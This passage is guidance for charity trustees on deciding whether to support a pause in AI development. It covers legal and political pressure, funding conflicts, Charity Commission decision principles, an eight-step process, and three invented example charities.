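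### Subpoenas and political pressure

In 2025 some nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents. NBC News identified at least seven recipients that October: Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

The subpoenas came from OpenAI's court case with Musk, who was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy served him one at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's requests included his private messages with California legislators about an AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. He also said insurers had since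 refused to cover the group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different explanation. He pointed out that Encode had filed a legal brief supporting Musk's position, and said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Encode denied taking money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great".

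OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying other critics, but that doesn't explain why it needed messages about a state bill that had nothing to do with his claim. Whatever OpenAI intended, an organisation with a handful of staff had to find a lawyer. The San Francisco Foundation, an ordinary grant-making charity, received a subpoena after it led a coalition asking California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A charity that only signed a general letter would be a much less likely target. One that joined or supported a lawsuit, as four American nonprofits did in November 2026, should expect to be made to hand over its emails.

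When a charity campaigns, criticism from politicians can also take up its staff's time. After the National Trust published a report in 2020 on its houses' links with slavery and colonialism, MPs and newspapers accused it of pursuing a political agenda. The Trust replied that researching its own properties was part of its work. In March 2021 the Charity Commission found no grounds for regulatory action, but by then the Trust's staff had spent months answering complaints.

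In November 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let the Treasury secretary revoke the tax exemption of nonprofits he judged to be supporting terrorism. Its sponsors said it would stop American charities from funding groups such as Hamas. Civil liberties organisations feared that a government could use it against critics without showing them all its evidence. The Senate did not pass it. An American board will reasonably consider the bill before contradicting the president about AI, even though it was not aimed at charities concerned about AI.

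### Money from AI companies

Charities increasingly depend on AI companies for money and software. Late in 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American nonprofits. Google offers eligible charities up to $10,000 a month of free search advertising, and Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts of up to 75 per cent. For a charity with 40 staff using a tool listed at £25 per person a month, a 75 per cent discount would save £9,000 a year.

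No AI company is known to have withdrawn a grant or discount because a charity supported a pause. The nearest precedent involves New America, a Washington think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google and the family foundation of its then chairman, Eric Schmidt. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who led a team at New America studying monopolies, published a statement praising a large European fine against Google. Two months later the think tank parted with him and his team. Lynn blamed Google's displeasure. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said he had not been open with colleagues, and Google denied any involvement.

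Companies can also influence charities without threats. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), compared American companies' charitable grants with public comments on proposed federal rules. Soon after a nonprofit received a company's money, it became more likely to comment on the same rule as that company, and their comments were more alike. The companies may have chosen nonprofits that already agreed with them. Even so, officials who thought the two organisations were independent were mistaken, because one had funded the other.

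A supplier can change its terms for ordinary commercial reasons too. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped giving nonprofits free licences for one of its main office packages and offered them discounts instead. A charity that avoids criticising a company for fear of losing cheap software may lose it anyway.

### Money from supporters of a pause

Some supporters of a pause are also rich. Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital tokens worth about $665 million at the time. FLI has since offered grants to organisations that involve their own communities in the debate about AI safety. Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety work, signed the 2023 letter although he had led an early investment in Anthropic, so a donor can have interests on both sides.

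FLI would say that it funds people to do work they believe in, as any foundation does. A sceptic could reply that a food bank with no previous interest in AI would look bought if it called for a pause a month after receiving a grant from FLI. A charity that opposed a pause after receiving a grant from OpenAI would face the same suspicion. Critics will find either grant in published accounts, so the charity does better to disclose the grant before they do.

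Some groups that want a pause have much less money. PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years, less than 0.1 per cent of the original value of Buterin's gift.

### What silence costs

No study appears to have found that a charity lost trust or influence by saying nothing about AI. This is only weak evidence that silence is safe, because silence gives researchers no event to measure, and the charity itself may never learn that officials left it out of a consultation.

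There is also little sign that the public expects charities to lead on AI. When FLI asked Americans in 2025 who should decide how advanced AI develops, their top choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies. In Quinnipiac's survey, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People might therefore listen to a charity they trust, but nobody has tested this.

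A much graver example comes from October 1942, when the International Committee of the Red Cross decided against a public appeal about wartime abuses of civilians, partly because it feared losing access to prisoners of war. At the time, it had information about the deportation and killing of Jews. The organisation has since described its failure to protect the Jews as the greatest in its history.

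The fear of losing access was reasonable. The founders of Médecins Sans Frontières included doctors frustrated by the Red Cross's silence in a later war. In 1985 the organisation publicly condemned forced relocations in Ethiopia. The government expelled its French section, and the section's patients there lost their doctors.

Both organisations knew first-hand what was happening, which made silence so serious. Few charities have such knowledge of frontier AI, but a helpline that hears from one caller after another harmed by the same chatbot does. If it says nothing, other people may be hurt before anyone else notices.

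## Reaching, recording and revising a decision

Trustees can't know in advance whether their charity will regret speaking about AI or staying silent, but they can decide in a way that they could defend in either case. For England and Wales, the standard is in the Charity Commission's *Decision-making for charity trustees* (CC27), which contains seven principles that judges developed when reviewing trustees' decisions. The Commission first collected them in 2013, according to its *Improving our trustee guidance on making decisions* (2024).

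Trustees must act within their powers and in good faith, inform themselves sufficiently, take account of relevant factors, disregard irrelevant ones, and manage conflicts of interest. Their decision must also be one that a reasonable board could have made. If somebody complains, the Charity Commission looks mainly at how the trustees decided and what they could reasonably have known at the time. A board that thought properly about whether to support a pause would not be at fault merely because AI later turned out to be more or less dangerous than it had expected.

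How much trustees need to find out depends on how costly, complex, urgent and controversial the decision is. Signing a letter about AI costs very little, but the subject is complex and people disagree strongly about it, so trustees need to know more than the low cost alone would require. They must also weigh the risks of doing nothing, so a board that lets a request expire unread has not properly decided to stay silent.

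Trustees' personal feelings about AI are irrelevant to the decision. Other people's feelings may be relevant if they affect the charity. The Commission gives the example of a charity that plans to sell land to a developer. Environmental complaints about the sale are unrelated to the charity's purpose, but they could matter if they reduced local support for the charity. Donors' views on an AI pause could matter in the same way.

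Directors of American charities owe similar duties of care and loyalty, mostly under state law. The steps below suit them too, if they also record any lobbying costs.

### Eight steps for one or two meetings

One person can draft answers to the first five steps on two pages before the board meets. Some requests will fail at the second step and need only one meeting. If the trustees want more evidence or a change to the text, they can decide at a second meeting.

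1. Write the exact proposal. "Support a pause" is too vague to vote on. The board needs the full text, confirmation from the organisers that it is final, and a check that it covers the six elements of a position. Even a short text can need interpreting. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* counts 30 words in the Statement on Superintelligence, yet its supporters disagree about whether it amounts to a ban. The board should write down what it takes the words to mean.

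2. State the link to the charity's purpose in one sentence, such as "Signing would help us relieve poverty in Leeds by…". Then try the sentence with a donkey sanctuary's name and purpose. If the reason for signing still works, the link is too general.

3. List the claims in the text and write a name beside each. It might be a caseworker who has checked the files or a specialist the board has questioned. If nobody can vouch for a claim, the charity should take it out, or decline to sign if the organisers won't. A speaker quoted in Civil Society's *Not engaging with AI could cause charities future issues, event hears* suggested inviting an AI expert to board meetings as a trustee or observer, and said that such people are often very excited about their work. An enthusiast can explain how a model works but should not be the only person vouching for a claim about its dangers. Mondaq's *Trustee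 Duties In The Age Of AI* also advises trustees to check board papers that AI helped to write. A chatbot's summary of a moratorium could easily leave out the word "sale".

4. Name the best alternative use of the time. It might be to ask the people the charity serves how they use AI, as UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) recommends. In the 30 hours that a modest campaign might take, a charity could interview 40 clients for 45 minutes each.

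5. Record conflicts of interest. Trustees with an interest on either side should declare it and leave the discussion. The charity's own investments are not a personal conflict, but they matter too. Andrew Harper told charity leaders that most of their organisations had money in AI companies, often among their largest holdings, Civil Society reported. The joint statement's demands on investors would apply to a charity with an endowment, so it should find out what it owns before signing.

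6. Choose an option. The trustees can sign, publish their own text, make a narrower demand, decline, or wait for a particular piece of evidence. Before joining others, they should read the list of signatories. OSCR advises Scottish charities to think about how campaigning with non-charities will look to the public. A trustee who strongly disagrees with the decision can ask for the minutes to record it. All the trustees remain jointly responsible, including any who missed the meeting, and should follow the decision.

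7. Assign a spokesperson, and agree which questions that person must bring back to the board. When the American digital rights group Fight for the Future responded to the AI company heads in September 2026, it attributed its words to its director, Evan Greer. Her message in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) was clear enough to repeat in an interview: distrust the industry, believe that the technology is dangerous, and demand strict regulation. Somebody should also approve social media posts, because trustees stay responsible for campaigning that they delegate.

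8. Set a review date and list the events that would reopen the matter sooner. Good examples are a bill reaching committee, a supplier withdrawing a tool, or caseworkers recording a twentieth case of a particular harm. "AI becomes more dangerous" is no use, because the trustees would disagree about whether it had happened.

The minutes should let someone who wasn't there understand the issues and the reasons for the decision. The board should attach the text it voted on and, if the decision involves political activity, the trustees' checklist from CC9. If it rejected professional advice, or didn't take any when people might expect it to, it should record why. The record of a decision to decline a minor request may need only four sentences.

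The three charities that follow are invented.

### Illustration 1: a food bank with 48 hours to answer

A coalition asks a food bank to sign the joint statement within two days. The chief executive wants to sign. She has read Harper's warning that services such as food banks and debt advice will end up paying for AI's rapid growth, and he may be right.

The trustees can't meet before Thursday. The governing document lets the chair make urgent decisions between meetings, but the board's written policy limits this to emergencies such as a flooded store. The Charity Commission also advises trustees not to delegate high-risk or novel decisions, and this one would be novel because the food bank has never taken a position on technology. Unclear authority can cause serious trouble. In *Regulator concludes case into Sentebale*, the Commission criticised a "confusing, convoluted and poorly governed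 process" for giving powers to the chair of Sentebale, a charity for young people in southern Africa.

The trustees could vote by email if their governing document allows it, but the Charity Commission's *Making decisions at a charity* tells them to take enough time to consider what they know and what else they need. Two facts settle the matter. The statement's signatories claim a record of documenting AI's harms, and the food bank has never asked its visitors about AI. And little depends on Thursday, since a global moratorium could take years to achieve. The chief executive declines, which she can do under her ordinary authority because it commits the charity to nothing:

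> Thank you for asking us. Our trustees cannot meet before Thursday, and we have no evidence of our own about how AI affects the people who use our food bank, so we are not signing. We will start asking them about this and tell you what we learn.

She reports this at the next board meeting. She also checks the published list, because some of the names on the 2023 pause letter were fake.

For six months, the food bank asks new visitors whether they lost work because an employer began using AI. If 30 out of 400 households say yes, the trustees would have good reason to ask ministers for faster benefit payments after redundancy, even though some households may be wrong about the cause. To sign a call for a moratorium, the trustees would also need reason to believe that more capable models would put more of their visitors out of work and that a moratorium would prevent this. The text would also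 have to avoid saying that they had spent years documenting harm.

### Illustration 2: a medical research charity that uses AI

A charity spends £6 million a year on research into a muscle-wasting disease. The same coalition asks it to sign the joint statement, and a technology trade body asks it to sign a letter saying that any pause in AI development would cause patients to die.

The research director asks every team which AI models it uses. Four use AI to look for possible drugs. Three use specialised models that predict protein shapes, and the fourth, a £400,000 project, subscribes to a frontier model. About 7 per cent of the charity's research spending therefore depends on a product that the moratorium could take off the market. The scientists want to keep their tools, so the board also questions a researcher from outside the charity, who thinks the fourth team would lose about a year.

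The charity's patient panel wants faster research, though several members say they would accept a delay if the danger were real. One trustee owns shares in an AI drug company and leaves the room. Nobody can vouch for the trade body's claim that any pause would cost lives, so the trustees decline that letter. They also decline the joint statement, and publish their own position:

> We oppose the moratorium proposed on 29 September because it could end the sale of a model that one of our research teams uses. We would not oppose a halt to training more powerful models if researchers could keep using existing ones. AI helps our scientists choose which compounds to test, but it has not yet produced a treatment for this disease.

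The fundraising team would rather leave out the last sentence, but that sentence keeps the charity from raising hopes as some supporters of hybrid embryo research did. The board also asks its spokesperson not to call people who want a halt enemies of medicine. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence acknowledge that AI tools may improve health, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed it, wants tools that help cure diseases, Castanet reported.

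The charity would drop its opposition if the coalition changed its demand so that it protected existing models. Because chest infections kill many of its patients, the charity might support a halt if specialists showed that the next models would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. But if newer models began finding promising compounds that older ones had missed, even a halt to training could delay a treatment, and the trustees would have to decide whether to oppose such a halt too.

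### Illustration 3: a national body with divided members

A body representing 3,000 charities receives letters from members who want it to support a moratorium and from members who would resign if it did. Many others may be torn, as Basker found, so the body asks members both whether they support a moratorium and what they would need if governments ordered a pause. Before seeing any answers, the board decides to adopt only positions that two thirds of members support.

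The body picks 600 members at random, and 510 answer after reminders. On a moratorium, 235 are in favour, 194 are against and 81 are unsure. Even if all 90 members who didn't answer were in favour, support would reach only 54 per cent. But 428 want at least three months' notice before a pause removes any tool they use. If all 90 opposed that, support would still be 71 per cent. The board publishes both results:

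> We have no position on a moratorium because our members disagree about it. Of the 510 who answered our survey, 235 were in favour, 194 were against and 81 were unsure. Most agree that charities need at least three months' notice before a pause removes any tool they use. We will help members on either side to publish their case.

The decision will disappoint members who think disaster is close and those who wanted the body to oppose a moratorium outright. The body can help both groups write to ministers. The board will survey a new sample if the government publishes a detailed proposal, because members may find a bill easier to judge than the idea of a moratorium. If ministers planned to withdraw existing tools within a month, the body could object immediately, since its members have already asked for notice.

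### How decisions go wrong

When trustees haven't read what they signed, the minutes often show it. For example, they might record only "AI letter: agreed", with no text attached. These trustees may be unable to tell a journalist whether they want existing chatbots switched off. Harper told charity leaders that an AI policy nobody has read is "insulation", meaning that it protects the organisation without governing anything. A public statement that the trustees haven't read doesn't protect the organisation, because its critics can read it.

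Overconfidence about technology shows in words such as "will", "proves" and "inevitable". Experts can be overconfident too, as the six-year forecast by the computing body BCS showed. Campaigners make the same mistake when they write that the next model will escape human control. A charity could more safely write that some AI researchers fear this and others disagree.

One person's view can also go out in the charity's name without approval. In August 2023 somebody at the RSPB, Britain's largest bird conservation charity, used an official account to call government ministers liars over plans to relax pollution rules. The chief executive, Beccy Speight, said she had not approved the post, and one of the charity's trustees criticised it publicly. The RSPB apologised and reported itself to the regulator, according to Civil Society's *Regulator engages with RSPB after controversial social media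 post* (2023). The Independent reported that the regulator concluded that the tone was inappropriate and that nobody at the right level had approved the post. The RSPB wrote in *Outcome of the Charity Commission’s regulatory review* that it had since tightened its procedures.

The chief executive did not write that post, but one who announced support for an AI pause without asking the board would be making a similar mistake. The warning sign is a public statement dated before any minute about it. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities (CC9)* forbids trustees to let a charity become a vehicle for the personal views of any trustee or employee. Chief executives can still sign public statements as private individuals. The Business Times reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and that the company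 published a separate response. A charity's chief executive could ask the organisers to leave out the charity's name or to print "in a personal capacity" beside the signature. Some readers will still associate the signature with the charity, so the chair should know beforehand.

A charity that calls for a ban on a tool it uses is likely to be found out through something as minor as a job advertisement that asks for experience with ChatGPT. UK Fundraising reported that only 36 per cent of small charities have an AI policy, so some boards may not know what their staff use. It helps to be open about it first, as Mason was about her magazine. A charity could add two sentences to its statement: "We use an AI system to translate leaflets. We would give it up if this moratorium took effect, and we have asked two volunteer translators to stand by." If the trustees can't honestly write the second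 sentence, they should ask for a narrower halt.

### Changing or withdrawing a position

A board that never reviews its position may not notice when events have made it out of date. For example, from January 2027, organisations that signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* may still have web pages demanding an agreement by a date that has passed. The Charity Commission expects trustees to regularly review decisions with long-term effects, and to be able to explain why any change of approach is in the charity's best interests.

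At the review, the board can go back to its list of claims and ask whether each person would still vouch for theirs. Some claims will probably have become stronger and others weaker. If the trustees keep the position, they should put a new date on it. If they change it, a short public note is enough:

> In 2025 we called for an international agreement on AI by the end of 2026, but governments did not reach one. We now support banning each companion chatbot for under-16s until it has passed an independent safety test, because our helpline has recorded 34 cases in which a companion chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm.

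To withdraw from a joint statement, the charity should write to the organisers, ask them to remove its name and check that they have. It should leave its old statement online with a link to the new one, so that it doesn't appear to be hiding its earlier position. News articles and archived copies will still list the charity as a supporter, so its spokesperson should be ready to explain the change.
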